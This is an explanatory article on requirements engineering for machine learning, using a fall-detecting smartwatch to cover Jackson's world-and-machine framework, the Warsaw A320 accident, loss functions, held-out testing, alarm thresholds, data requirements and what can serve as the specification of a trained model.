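# Requirements engineering for machine learning and the underspecification problem

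## What is a requirement, and how does a trained model come to behave as it does?

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with finding out what people need from a system, writing it down, and checking that the finished system provides it. In machine learning, a computer derives a program's behaviour from examples, instead of a programmer writing the rules by hand. Requirements engineering is hard to apply to machine learning because training changes what a requirement is. Examples and a numerical score largely replace the written statement, and they leave open a good deal that people cared about, a gap researchers call underspecification.

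A smartwatch that detects falls can introduce both fields. Older people who fall may be unable to get up alone, and many dislike wearing a visible alarm. The textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements* describes smartwatch software that recognises a fall from accelerometer and gyroscope readings (measurements of acceleration and rotation) and contacts emergency services through the wearer's phone.

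### What requirements engineers do

Nuseibeh and Easterbrook's *Requirements Engineering* defines the field as the process of discovering the purpose of a software system. The *Software Requirements* chapter of the profession's reference guide divides the work into elicitation, analysis, specification and validation.

Elicitation means finding out what the people concerned need. For the watch, those people include caregivers and ambulance crews as well as wearers. First answers are often unreliable. *Gathering Requirements* notes that prospective wearers may ask for fully automatic calls, then change their minds once a hand gesture has triggered one. Developers can provoke that reaction before any detector exists with a "wizard-of-oz" test, in which a person watches the test user on video and sends the alerts by hand.

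During analysis, the team deals with conflicts found during elicitation. If some wearers want automatic calls and others want to confirm each one, the team might settle on an automatic call after 30 seconds unless the wearer presses "I'm fine". During specification, the team writes down the result precisely enough to build from. During validation, the team shows the people concerned a document or prototype and asks whether it is what they need. An emergency service might then reveal that it won't answer automated calls without a contract.

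Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks it against what people need. A watch can meet its specification and still fail validation, usually because a need was never written down. The IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* names two main problems with requirements in real projects. They can be incomplete, meaning that nobody told the engineers about some needs, or ambiguous, meaning that a statement has several readings and only one is right.

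### The world and the machine

Michael Jackson (1997) explains in *The meaning of requirements* how a correct program can fail people. He separates the machine, which is the computer and the software that developers build, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will judge the machine's effects. The two interact only through shared phenomena, such as a button press or a signal to a motor. Requirements concern the environment, mostly the parts that the machine cannot reach directly.

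Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where someone has pressed a button. The software can only switch a motor and read a sensor, so Jackson lists facts about the equipment that connect these to the car's position. With the motor running upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The sensor at a floor turns on when the car is 8.25 inches below it. Once the motor stops, the car rises another 8 inches and halts. So a program that starts the motor, waits for the sensor and cuts the power will leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. Nobody could deduce this from the program alone. If wear in the brake stretched those 8 inches to 14, the program would still do what it was written to do, but the car would stop nearly six inches too high.

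Software alone cannot meet some requirements. Suppose the customer also wants the lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot identify who got out, so the customer needs different equipment before better software can help.

Jackson and Pamela Zave developed this into a general framework, which they published in 1997 as "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Zave later summed up its message bluntly by saying that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". The framework uses four kinds of statement or object, and the watch provides an example of each.

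| Term | What it concerns | Example for the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What should be true in the world | A wearer who falls gets help. |
| Domain assumption | What the developers take to be true of the world | Emergency responders come when the phone calls them. |
| Specification | What a software component should output for its inputs | The controller outputs "call responders" 30 seconds after the input "fall detected", unless "I'm fine" arrives first. |
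| Implementation | The program that runs | The controller's code, including its timer. |

Two conditions tie these together. Write A for the assumptions, S for the specifications, R for the requirement and I for the implementation:

A, S ⊢ R

I ⊨ S

The first line means that the requirement follows from the assumptions and the specifications alone. If the deduction needs any other fact about the world, that fact is an unwritten assumption. The second line means that the program satisfies the specification.

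For the watch, the deduction has several steps, and any of them can fail. When a wearer falls, the watch is on the wrist and its sensors track the movement (assumptions), so the readings have the pattern of a fall. A detector outputs "fall detected" for such readings, and 30 seconds later the controller outputs "call responders" (specifications). The phone has a signal and somebody comes (assumptions). A timer that runs for 120 seconds violates the controller's specification, and ordinary testing will probably find the error. If a storm takes down the phone network, an assumption is false, and the wearer gets no help even though every program is correct. According to *Gathering Requirements*, engineers focus mostly on program errors, although false assumptions matter more in nearly all discussions of safety.

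Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that A and R are claims about the real world, so whether the whole argument holds is an empirical matter, despite the logical notation. The argument can hold in one place and fail in another. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, imagines a door that opens to a valid password, in a building that only authorised people should enter. The lock may work well in an office but fail in a care home, where residents who forget their passwords share them.

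Jackson asks developers to give each basic term in a requirement a "designation", a rule for recognising what the term refers to in the world. Without one, developers might disagree about whether someone who slides slowly from a chair to the carpet has had a "fall".

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Software engineers have used the accident ever since as an example of a program that met its specification while the system failed.

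Airliners slow down after landing with the help of ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wing and destroy its lift, and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in flight, so the A320 kept them locked until its sensors indicated that it was on the ground, and the crew could not override the lock. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers needed either compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which takes at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both. The reversers needed compressed shock absorbers on both gears, regardless of wheel speed. (*Gathering Requirements* gives the wheel-speed alternative for the reversers too, but the official report contradicts this.)

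Other pilots had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew came in about 20 knots fast. They also had a strong tailwind, and they banked to the right against a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Four seconds later the crew set the thrust reversers to full, but this had no effect. The lock did not release until the left gear registered contact, nine seconds after the right, at 1,525 metres.

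Leyman (1996) reconstructed the forces in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*. At 152 knots, the wings still carried about 51.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight of just under 59 tonnes. That left about 7 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both shock absorbers took more than 12 tonnes.

The requirement was that the spoilers and reversers stay shut in the air and work on the runway. The specification mentioned only loads and wheel speeds. To connect the two, the designers had to assume that an aircraft on the runway always presses down on both legs or, for the spoilers, spins both sets of wheels. That assumption was false for nine seconds, so the system failed to meet the runway part of the requirement, though it met the other part throughout. The commission reported no malfunction in the software.

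Accounts differ on which assumption was at fault. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, credits the example to Jackson and suggests that the designers may have assumed that wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. That assumption fails when tyres skid on a film of water. Judging by the official conditions, the assumption about weight was at least as important, because both devices depended on it.

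The software was also only a small part of the explanation. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and listed the aircraft's design among the things that affected their actions. Leyman estimated that the aircraft would have stopped at about 2,745 metres, just inside the runway, if the lock had released on contact by one main gear and the nose wheel and nothing else had changed. It would have stopped at about 2,225 metres if the landing had stayed within the airline's own limits for speed and tailwind.

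### Supervised learning

The watch's controller is ordinary code, like the A320's lock. The detector that feeds it is much harder to write. A rule such as "a sharp jolt followed by stillness" can mistake dropping into an armchair for a fall, and it misses wearers who fall and keep moving. Developers usually train such a component instead, most often by supervised learning.

They begin with labelled examples. Suppose each example is three seconds of recording, with 50 readings a second from each of six sensor channels, or 900 numbers in all. Each example also has a label, which is 1 for a fall and 0 for anything else. Somebody has to supply the labels, perhaps from video, and decide whether the slow slide from the chair counts as a fall.

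Next the developers choose a model, a formula that turns the 900 numbers into one output between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability of a fall. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest version, the model multiplies each reading by its own weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A neural network chains many such sums together and may have thousands to billions of weights. The weights determine which pattern the model expresses, out of those the formula allows.

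Training also needs a fitness function, a numerical score for how well the outputs match the labels. When training minimises the score, people call it the loss. A common choice is

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log f(xᵢ; w) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − f(xᵢ; w)) ]

where n is the number of examples, xᵢ a recording, yᵢ its label, w the weights and f the model. For each example only one of the two terms in the bracket survives. If the recording is a fall and the model outputs 0.9, that example adds about 0.11 to the sum before averaging. An output of 0.1 for the same fall adds about 2.3, so a confident mistake costs some twenty times as much as a confident success.

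Then comes optimisation. Calculus gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. An optimiser moves all the weights a little way in those directions and repeats the calculation, typically thousands of times or more:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) contains the slopes of the loss for all the weights, and η is the step size. Each step usually uses a small batch of examples. The developers never state what a fall looks like in the sensor data. Any rule the detector follows is in the final weights, and in a large network nobody can identify it just by reading them.

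A trained model's behaviour also depends partly on chance. A neural network normally starts from random weights, and the optimiser takes the examples in a shuffled order. A number called the random seed determines both. Two runs with the same data, model and settings but different seeds generally end with different weights.

### What a held-out test measures

A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will work on new ones, because a model with enough weights can fit quirks specific to those recordings. So developers set some examples aside before training and run the finished model on them, which is called a held-out test.

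The justification for testing on held-out data is statistical. If the held-out recordings are independent draws from the same distribution as the training data, the model's average score on them estimates its average score on further draws from that distribution. This estimate can be precise even though nobody can read the model line by line. Suppose the detector classifies 95% of 2,000 held-out recordings correctly. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000), or about half a percentage point, so the true average probably lies between 94% and 96%.

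The held-out score is reliable only if developers split and use the data carefully. If recordings of one wearer appear on both sides of the split, the score can overstate how well the detector will do on new wearers. If developers try fifty models and keep the one with the best held-out score, some of that score is luck. They often keep a separate portion of the data for such choices and call it the validation set, which is unrelated to validation in the requirements sense.

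Even a careful test yields an average, which can hide failures. If one recording in a hundred is a fall, a detector that never reports a fall is right 99% of the time. So developers often look at recall, the share of real falls that the detector catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real. The two can differ widely. In Berry's example, 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign. A system that returns 400 images, 190 of them correct, has a recall of 95% and a precision of 47.5%.

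A detector can also have high overall accuracy while failing on a small group. Tremor from Parkinson's disease, for example, disturbs accelerometer readings. If 40 of the 2,000 held-out recordings came from wearers with a tremor, a detector could get all 40 wrong and lose only two percentage points of accuracy.

The estimate also does not extend to data from other places. *Gathering Requirements* describes a hypothetical fall detector whose training recordings all came from one network of senior homes. Its buyers live in their own houses, where plush carpets change the pattern of acceleration in a fall. Held-out recordings from the senior homes would come from the same floors as the training data, so the detector could score extremely well without being tested on a fall on carpet.

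## What changes when training data and a fitness function produce the rules?

Recording falls in only one network of senior homes made the hypothetical fall detector work only on hard floors, though nobody decided that it should. Vogelsang and Borg (2019) argue in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* that choices like this are part of requirements work. Training generates the rules, so whoever picks the examples and the fitness function determines much of what the system will do. Vogelsang and Borg say that data scientists mostly made these choices, aiming to improve their models. The choices should be based on what clients and users need, and understanding those needs is a requirements engineer's job.

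Vogelsang and Borg call this way of making software "Software 2.0", a name they take from Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla. *Wasted large language models* (2026) recounts that in 2017 Karpathy popularised the idea that neural networks are Software 2.0, in which the weights hold the instructions that programmers used to write as code. In a later restatement that Willison (2025) quotes, developers specify an objective, such as classification accuracy, and use gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of weights, to search the space of possible programs for one that scores well. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* adds Karpathy's contrast between Software 1.0, which easily automates what people can specify, and Software 2.0, which easily automates what they can verify. "Verify" here means that a computer can score attempts automatically, which is looser than checking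 them against a specification. For the watch, a computer can score whether the detector's output matches a label but not whether the wearer got help, so training has to aim at the label.

### Four interviews

Vogelsang and Borg based their findings on interviews of about an hour each with four data scientists. Two worked in research and had three to four years' experience. Another had more than 20 years' experience and was working on data-driven systems for cars, and the last had spent four years in finance, modelling creditworthiness and loan losses. Vogelsang asked them how they find out, record and test what a client expects. The two researchers then labelled passages of the transcripts and compared those that shared a label, a method called thematic coding. Some labels came from their research questions and others from what the interviewees said about requirements. Each researcher coded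 two transcripts and checked the other's coding.

Vogelsang and Borg interviewed only four people, so their study can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Later surveys of practitioners are better evidence of prevalence. None of the four was a client or a requirements engineer, so the remark that customers don't understand performance measures is one data scientist's opinion. Several recommendations are the researchers' own inferences, and one interviewee flatly disagreed with them about requirements for data. The small sample matters less where a finding describes a mechanism, because a reader can often check the mechanism with arithmetic.

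### Performance targets become functional requirements

A functional requirement concerns what a system does, not how fast or securely it does it. The interviewee from the car industry counted predictive power as one, which makes sense for a detector. A sorting routine that fails to sort has a bug, but any realistic fall detector will miss some falls, so "detects falls" means little as a requirement until somebody specifies how many it must detect. In *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, a review of 163 papers, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2022) likewise treat measures such as precision and recall as acceptance criteria.

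The choice of measure can decide whether a useless model passes. One interviewee described a program for finding errors in a dataset where 10% of the entries are wrong. A model that never reports an error would be 90% accurate, so a contract that asked only for 90% accuracy would oblige the client to accept it. The interviewee preferred recall for this task because such a model finds none of the errors and so has a recall of zero.

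Precision is hard to judge without knowing how common the target is. Suppose a model picks out women between 20 and 40, who make up 15% of a population, and 60% of its picks are correct. Random picks would be correct only 15% of the time, so 60% is better than it may sound. The ratio of the two, 60/15 = 4, is called lift. If the target group were half the population, the same precision would give a lift of only 1.2. The interviewee from the car industry liked lift because most people forget that precision depends on how common the target is.

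Lift can also be misleading when the target is very rare. Suppose the detector catches 90% of falls and wrongly reports a fall in 1% of other recordings. If one recording in 100 is a fall, about 48% of the alarms are real, a lift of 48. If one recording in 10,000 is a fall, which is still far more than in ordinary life, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. The lift rises to 89, but the wearer gets about 111 false alarms for every real one.

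A target also needs to specify which recordings count. In *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012) tested 13 published algorithms, all older ones with hand-set thresholds, on waist-sensor recordings of 29 real falls. The algorithms detected 57% of the falls on average, far below the results their developers had reported for simulated falls. To measure false alarms, the researchers divided recordings of daily life into 10,050 one-minute windows. They kept only the 1,170 with substantial movement, because no algorithm raised an alarm in the others. On average, the algorithms raised no alarm in 83% of the windows they kept. If the researchers had also counted the resting periods, the same number of false alarms would have given a figure of 98%.

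### Where to set the alarm

A detector that outputs a probability still needs a threshold above which it raises the alarm, and the right threshold depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let p be the probability that a recording shows a fall. Write C_FN for the cost of a missed fall (a false negative), compared with catching it, and C_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a false positive), compared with staying silent. Silence then costs p × C_FN on average, and an alarm costs (1 − p) × C_FP. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

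(1 − p) C_FP < p C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed fall and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, or 50%. If a missed fall is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, and the watch should call for help even when a recording is 94% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a comparable example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

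The cost ratio is a requirement, whoever sets it. It expresses how many false alarms people will accept to avoid missing a fall, and accelerometer data cannot supply it. A wearer who lives alone may want a much higher ratio than an ambulance service does. If nobody discusses the ratio, the developers may leave the threshold at 50%, which treats a missed fall and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that judging a detector by its accuracy makes the same assumption. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them.

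The ratio also depends on the rest of the system. The controller waits 30 seconds for the wearer to press "I'm fine", so some false alarms are only a minor nuisance instead of a needless ambulance call. If that halved the average cost of a false alarm, the ratio would rise from 19 to 38 and the best threshold would fall to 1/39, or about 2.6%. A team that changes the button therefore ought to reconsider the detector too.

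Developers can also change the effective ratio without touching the threshold. When one kind of example is rare, they often discard many of the common kind to balance the data. Suppose they keep one in 19 of the non-fall recordings and leave the threshold at 50%. A type of recording that included one fall for every 19 harmless movements now includes equal numbers of each, so a model that fits the new data will raise the alarm at what used to be a 5% probability. If falls make up 1% of the original data and the developers balance them fully, the effective threshold becomes 1%, as if a missed fall were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Elkan proved the general formula, but also argued that rebalancing had little effect on some standard learning methods of the time. He advised training on the data as they are and applying the threshold afterwards.

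All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are right. A model is calibrated if, among the recordings to which it gives an 80% chance of being a fall, about 80% are falls. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, note that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Developers can compensate by correcting the outputs or moving the threshold. Neither step helps when the model gives the same probability to recordings whose true probabilities differ. Suppose it outputs 4% for a batch in which half the recordings have an 8% chance of being a fall and the other half have none. The model is perfectly calibrated on that batch, but with a threshold of 5% it never raises the alarm, even for the recordings whose 8% chance is above the threshold.

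### Requirements on data

Vogelsang and Borg suggest treating data requirements as a new class of requirement, covering how to collect the data, what format to use and what range of values to include. The interviewee from the car industry disagreed: "You could try, but it won't help." In his view, a data scientist has to make the most of whatever data there are. This fairly describes a project that inherits a client's old records, but the makers of a watch can choose whom to record. Even with inherited records, a team can check the data against a written requirement and find that they are not good enough to go ahead.

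A fall detector's behaviour depends first on how its training data is collected. Bagalà and colleagues estimated that capturing 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of recording, so developers mostly ask volunteers to fall on purpose. These volunteers know they are about to fall, and they land on something soft. In *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018) conclude that simulations miss much of the range of real falls and that detectors developed on them do poorly on real data.

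Data can also be misleading because of why people recorded them. The interviewee from the car industry had seen a client use the same records to train a model and to monitor the staff who entered them. The staff entered whatever satisfied the incentive system. The model seemed to work well during development but was useless once deployed. A held-out test set would not have exposed the problem if it came from the same records.

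Labelling determines which events the model learns to classify as falls. Bagalà and colleagues counted any unexpected event in which a person came to rest on the ground, the floor or a "lower level". Of the 32 falls they originally collected, four ended on a bed or sofa. If only the floor counted, those four would have the label 0, and training would make a detector less likely to raise an alarm for similar movements. Jackson described the same designation problem, but here the answer goes into the training data, where users never see it.

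Training labels can come from a source that nobody designed for the purpose. *Machine Learning Software Engineering in Practice* (Rahman, Rivera and colleagues, 2019) describes a project with the software company SAP to build a model that would find errors in shop transactions, which clerks had been correcting by hand. If a clerk had changed the payment method code, the researchers labelled the original code as an error. An error that everyone had overlooked could therefore enter the data as a correct entry. A second model learned to propose the clerks' replacement values, including any that were wrong. Rahman and colleagues warn that manual corrections can introduce new errors.

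To keep the inputs to a manageable length, the researchers in the same project left out the outliers, which were transactions with more than 20 items. This was sensible and still covered most sales, but the model was neither trained nor tested on large shopping trips, so its behaviour on them can only be guessed. Fall data raise a similar issue. Bagalà and colleagues excluded three falls because the acceleration exceeded the sensor's range, which was reasonable in a comparison of algorithms. A developer who did the same with training data would remove some of the hardest impacts.

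More data will not necessarily fix such gaps. Suppose the detector catches 95% of falls on hard floors and 60% on carpet, and half of its buyers' falls happen on carpet, so it catches 77.5% overall. Ten times as many recordings from the senior homes would give the developers a more precise estimate of the 95%, but would probably do little to improve detection on carpet. A few hundred recordings of falls on carpet could improve it much more. Vogelsang and Borg conclude that requirements on quantity should concern the diversity of examples instead of their number. That is slightly too strong, because one of their interviewees said that a model learns nothing from a single case of a disease. A useful requirement needs a minimum number for each kind of case, such as at least 300 falls on carpet from at least 50 wearers, all with the watch on the wrist.

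Fall detection itself provides some evidence that varied training data helps. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a detector trained on laboratory falls designed to include the most common circumstances of real ones. It detected 8 of 10 real falls, and its developers partly credited the training data. But they had also replaced hand-set thresholds with machine learning, and ten falls are too few to show whether this detector is better or worse than the best of the older algorithms, which detected 83% in the test by Bagalà and colleagues.

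*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) lists other things a data requirement can cover, including access rights, how fresh the data must be and how long a company may keep it.

### Training as compilation

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist of 28 tests based on experience at Google, compares training a model to compiling a program. A compiler turns human-readable source code into a binary that a processor can run. In this comparison, the source is both code and training data, so the data need tests, as code does. For example, a team might write down that an adult's height lies between one and ten feet and have software check every record. The trained model corresponds to the binary, so a team should be able to debug it, monitor it and go back to an earlier version. Vogelsang and Borg add that training data also need specified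 and validated requirements.

Training data determines less about a model than source code does about a binary. Source code in a well-defined language determines what a correct binary must do with any input, and a compiler that changes this has a bug. Training examples specify the correct output only for those examples, so the model's behaviour on other inputs also depends on the type of model, the optimiser and chance. Breck and colleagues acknowledge that two models trained on the same data can disagree about individual examples even when their overall scores match. Fixing the random seed does not always prevent this, because parallel processes may handle the data in a different order each time. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) reports that models can differ even when trained with the same procedure, data and software seed, and attributes the differences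 to sources such as the hardware.

Repairs also work differently. A programmer who finds the controller's timer set to 120 seconds can change that number and see what else uses it. If the detector mistakes dropping into an armchair for a fall, the developers can add armchair recordings and retrain it, but retraining also changes the weights that determine how the detector responds to other movements. A compiler rejects many malformed programs, while training can finish on wrong labels without an error message.

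### Explanation, discrimination and consent

In ordinary code, a reviewer can find a line that raises the insurance premium by 20% if the customer is a woman, but a trained model may have the same effect without containing any such line. Vogelsang and Borg therefore expect some quality requirements, starting with explainability, to matter more than before. One interviewee distinguished explaining what a model has learned overall from explaining a single prediction. The interviewee from finance said that clients usually preferred a model they could understand, even if it predicted less well, so somebody has to decide how much predictive power to give up. Somebody also has to decide which decisions need an explanation, a question Vogelsang and Borg found that machine learning researchers had neglected while concentrating on explanation techniques.

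They call another requirement freedom from discrimination, and define it as "using only logics of discrimination that are societally and legally accepted". Every classifier discriminates in the sense of telling cases apart, so the requirement has to specify which grounds are unacceptable. Gender, for example, may be illegal to use in setting an insurance premium but essential in a medical system. The data alone cannot determine which grounds are acceptable, and one interviewee stressed that developers need to know in advance which attributes to protect.

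Vogelsang and Borg suggest removing protected attributes from the training data, or checking afterwards which features the model relies on. Removing an attribute can fail when another feature, such as a postcode, is closely correlated with it. Breck and colleagues recommend testing for such correlations and comparing a model's outputs across groups of users. They also met a Google team that thought its speech system could not be biased because it received only "vectors of numbers". The team reconsidered when asked whether the system worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

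The interviewees' legal difficulties mostly concerned consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, companies that rely on people's consent must say what they will use the data for. The interviewee from the car industry might expect a model to need 20 out of 100 features, without knowing which 20 until after training. He therefore had to ask for consent to use all 100, and his legal department objected that collecting the 80 unused ones was illegal. Another interviewee noted that when a person withdraws consent, removing that person's influence from a model may require retraining it. These are data scientists' accounts of the law in 2019, not legal opinions, but the problem they describe is real, because the team has to state which data it needs before it can run the experiment to find out.

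### Validation continues in operation

Vogelsang and Borg distinguish expected performance, which a team can check as soon as training ends, from desired performance in use, which it can check only later. They propose checking expected performance on the training data, though held-out data would be safer. For desired performance, all four interviewees thought teams must monitor the data a system receives and retrain the system regularly. The requirements engineer should specify when to retrain and which anomalies should prompt concern.

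Alenezi expresses the idea as a condition that must keep holding:

c_t ∈ A(S_t) for every time t

Here c_t is the system in use at time t, including its code, data and model. S_t is a set of evaluation data with measures and thresholds, and A(S_t) is the set of systems that meet every threshold. Researchers disagree about whether S_t counts as a specification, but the time subscripts matter either way. A detector can stop meeting its requirement without any change to its code or weights, perhaps because a new group of customers moves differently. The team then also has to update the evaluation data, or the detector will keep scoring well on the old test.

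Monitoring can be hard even for experienced teams. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that few tested whether a system computed its inputs the same way in training and in use, although differences between the two had caused failures across many teams. Watch developers might introduce such a difference by smoothing the sensor readings one way in the laboratory and another way on the device.

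The correct labels may also be missing. When the watch raises a false alarm, the wearer presses "I'm fine", and the developers can record a mistake. When it misses a fall, it records nothing unusual, and the developers learn of the fall only if somebody tells them. They can therefore estimate precision from ordinary use much more easily than recall, even if they have decided that a missed fall is 19 times worse than a false alarm. To validate recall, the more important part of the requirement, they need a separate way of finding out about falls, such as regular calls to a sample of wearers.

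## What counts as the specification of a trained model?

Suppose one of those calls reveals that the watch missed a fall. If the controller had waited 120 seconds instead of 30, the developers could point to the sentence in its specification that it violated, but they have no such sentence for a detector that failed to recognise the fall. Researchers have proposed substitutes, including the training data, the test data and a set of target scores. The main purpose of a specification is to let somebody decide that a component is wrong, so the test for each substitute is whether it allows that decision.

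### Fit instead of correctness

In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) compare tax software with a system that captions photographs. A tax return is either right or wrong, and nobody would accept a program that gets 98% of them right. Captions have no comparable rule, and people may disagree about them. In the captioning system, one model lists the objects in a photograph, another writes 500 candidate sentences, and a third picks the best. For one photograph, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The object detector had reported a blender with low confidence, the language model had written an odd sentence about it, and the ranking model had picked that sentence. All three models did badly, but they had no specifications, so nobody could say that any of them had violated one.

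Kästner (2025) concludes in the textbook *Machine Learning in Production* that a single wrong prediction is not a bug. A function that computes the next day's date has a bug if it is wrong for any valid date, even if the developers decide not to fix it. Developers of a model that looks for cancer in scans expect some wrong predictions, so they would not reject the model because of one. Kästner attributes the difference to the fact that nobody can write down the rule for a correct output, which is why the developers used machine learning. Randomness does not explain it, since most trained models always give the same output for the same input. He advises against the term "model bug" and asks instead whether a model fits its purpose. An accuracy of 10% may be enough in drug discovery, where people can sift through many false leads, while 99% could be far too low for avoiding aircraft collisions.

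The missing rule only partly explains why people don't call a wrong output a bug. They can often tell that one output is wrong without having a rule for all of them. For example, a biopsy can show that a particular scan was of a cancer, and a wearer on the floor has certainly fallen. The other reason is that people agreed in advance to accept some errors.

Kästner also argues that machine learning resembles requirements engineering more than coding. A requirements engineer generalises from interviews to a specification, and training generalises from examples to a model. On this view, checking the model with customers is validation, because there is no earlier specification to verify it against. *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, the lecture slides from a Carnegie Mellon University course he teaches with Sherry Wu, calls this a "pet theory". According to Berry, Kästner's 2020 essay on the subject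 makes engineering the training data a requirements task, so the data become part of the specification. In the textbook, Kästner suggests that the learned model could be the specification and the code that runs it the implementation.

Neither version gives a way to show that a model is wrong. If the weights are the specification, the detector satisfies it whatever it outputs, and only the code around it can be wrong. If the training data are the specification, the detector could violate it by disagreeing with a label. But a table that stored every training recording with its label would satisfy it and be useless for new falls. Disagreeing with a mistaken label would also make the detector better. Kästner would probably accept this, since he thinks people should judge a model by its fit. Still, a customer who wants to return the watch needs an agreed standard of fit.

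### Test data as the requirement

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Their examples come from automated driving. They reviewed 366 measures in an international standard for software quality. They judged, for example, that the number of incorrect functions cannot be measured properly for learned models, because nobody can say precisely what the correct function is.

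Since held-out data usually come from the same pool as the training data, Kuwajima and colleagues want developers and their client to agree at the start which conditions the test data must cover and in what proportions. In their example, 40% of the data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. Each condition also has its own targets. The model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on fine days, when many people are out walking, and 85% of each on fine nights.

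Separate targets expose failures that an overall average would hide. If pedestrians are spread across the conditions in the same proportions as the data, the targets in the example average 88%. A model could reach that average by recognising 95% of pedestrians on fine days, 90% on fine nights and rainy days, and only 50% on rainy nights. It would meet a contract that specified only the average, but miss the rainy-night target of 85% by 35 percentage points.

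Kuwajima and colleagues propose that engineers write down as much as they can and let examples cover the rest. No description of a pedestrian can cover every case, such as someone carrying an umbrella or a large bag. For the watch, engineers might write that the detector reports slow slides from a chair to the floor, and use recordings to show what such a slide looks like in the sensor data. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest measuring the share of written statements that have sample data. This would reveal a lack of recordings of falls on carpet, but a statement with one recording would count as much as a statement with 300.

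This scheme does let somebody reject a model, and it gives developers more freedom than Kästner's. If the training data are only a design, developers can replace them whenever they like, as long as the new model passes the test. The client would have a say in every change if the data were part of the requirement.

The scheme's weakness is that developers ought to study a specification closely, but a test score is reliable only if they have not tuned the model to the test data. Kuwajima and colleagues increase this risk by proposing that developers design the training data to achieve high performance on the test data. The obvious remedy is to give developers the written conditions and targets while someone else keeps the recordings.

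### Measures, thresholds and context

A model can meet every agreed target and still be unsuitable, because the right targets depend on what people will do with the outputs. Berry therefore includes the context of use in the specification, along with the measures and their acceptable values. In Berry's stop-sign example, a program returns 400 of 1,000 images, including 190 of the 200 that contain a sign, which gives the recall of 95% and precision of 47.5% mentioned earlier. Berry adds a measure called summarization, which is the share of the images that nobody has to look through any more:

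1 − 400/1,000 = 60%

Suppose a team wants the images to train another stop-sign detector. Someone can check all 400 and discard the 210 that have no sign. That person would have to look at five images for every sign found when searching by hand, but only about two when using the program. The poor precision adds some checking time, but the false positives never reach the finished dataset.

In a self-driving car, nobody has time to check the detections. A detector with the same precision would make the car brake for signs that aren't there more often than for real ones, and the drivers behind might run into it. So the same detector, with the same scores, could meet the specification for building a dataset but violate the one for driving.

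However, checking cannot recover the ten signs that the program missed. Berry wants recall to be at least as high as people achieve on the same task, and guesses that this is about 99% for stop signs, but says the guess needs testing. If the guess is right, the program's recall of 95% is too low even for building the dataset. The program passes only if people looking through 1,000 images miss at least 5% of the signs. That is plausible for such tedious work, but nobody has measured the rate, so we don't know whether the program in Berry's own example passes.

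If one measure just misses its threshold while the others beat theirs, Berry expects engineers to use their judgement about whether to accept the model. This makes the specification a weaker basis for rejecting a model, since a supplier can argue that 84% is close enough to 85%. A team could avoid the argument by using its judgement to set the thresholds and then applying them strictly.

It also matters which component the thresholds apply to. Berry describes a medical start-up with several models that each have close to human-level precision but recall of at most 50%. Because the models mostly find different cases, Berry suggests running them all and combining the results. Two models that each found a different half of the cases would together find all of them, although each alone would fail a 90% recall target. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception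 Systems* (2023) described a similar approach, in which several algorithms and sensors work in parallel so that they are unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian.

### What a person can see

A stop-sign detector with human recall and precision could still cause more accidents than a human driver, contrary to what Berry argues, because its errors may fall on different signs. A driver might miss a sign behind a tree, while the detector might miss one in plain view because of frost on the camera.

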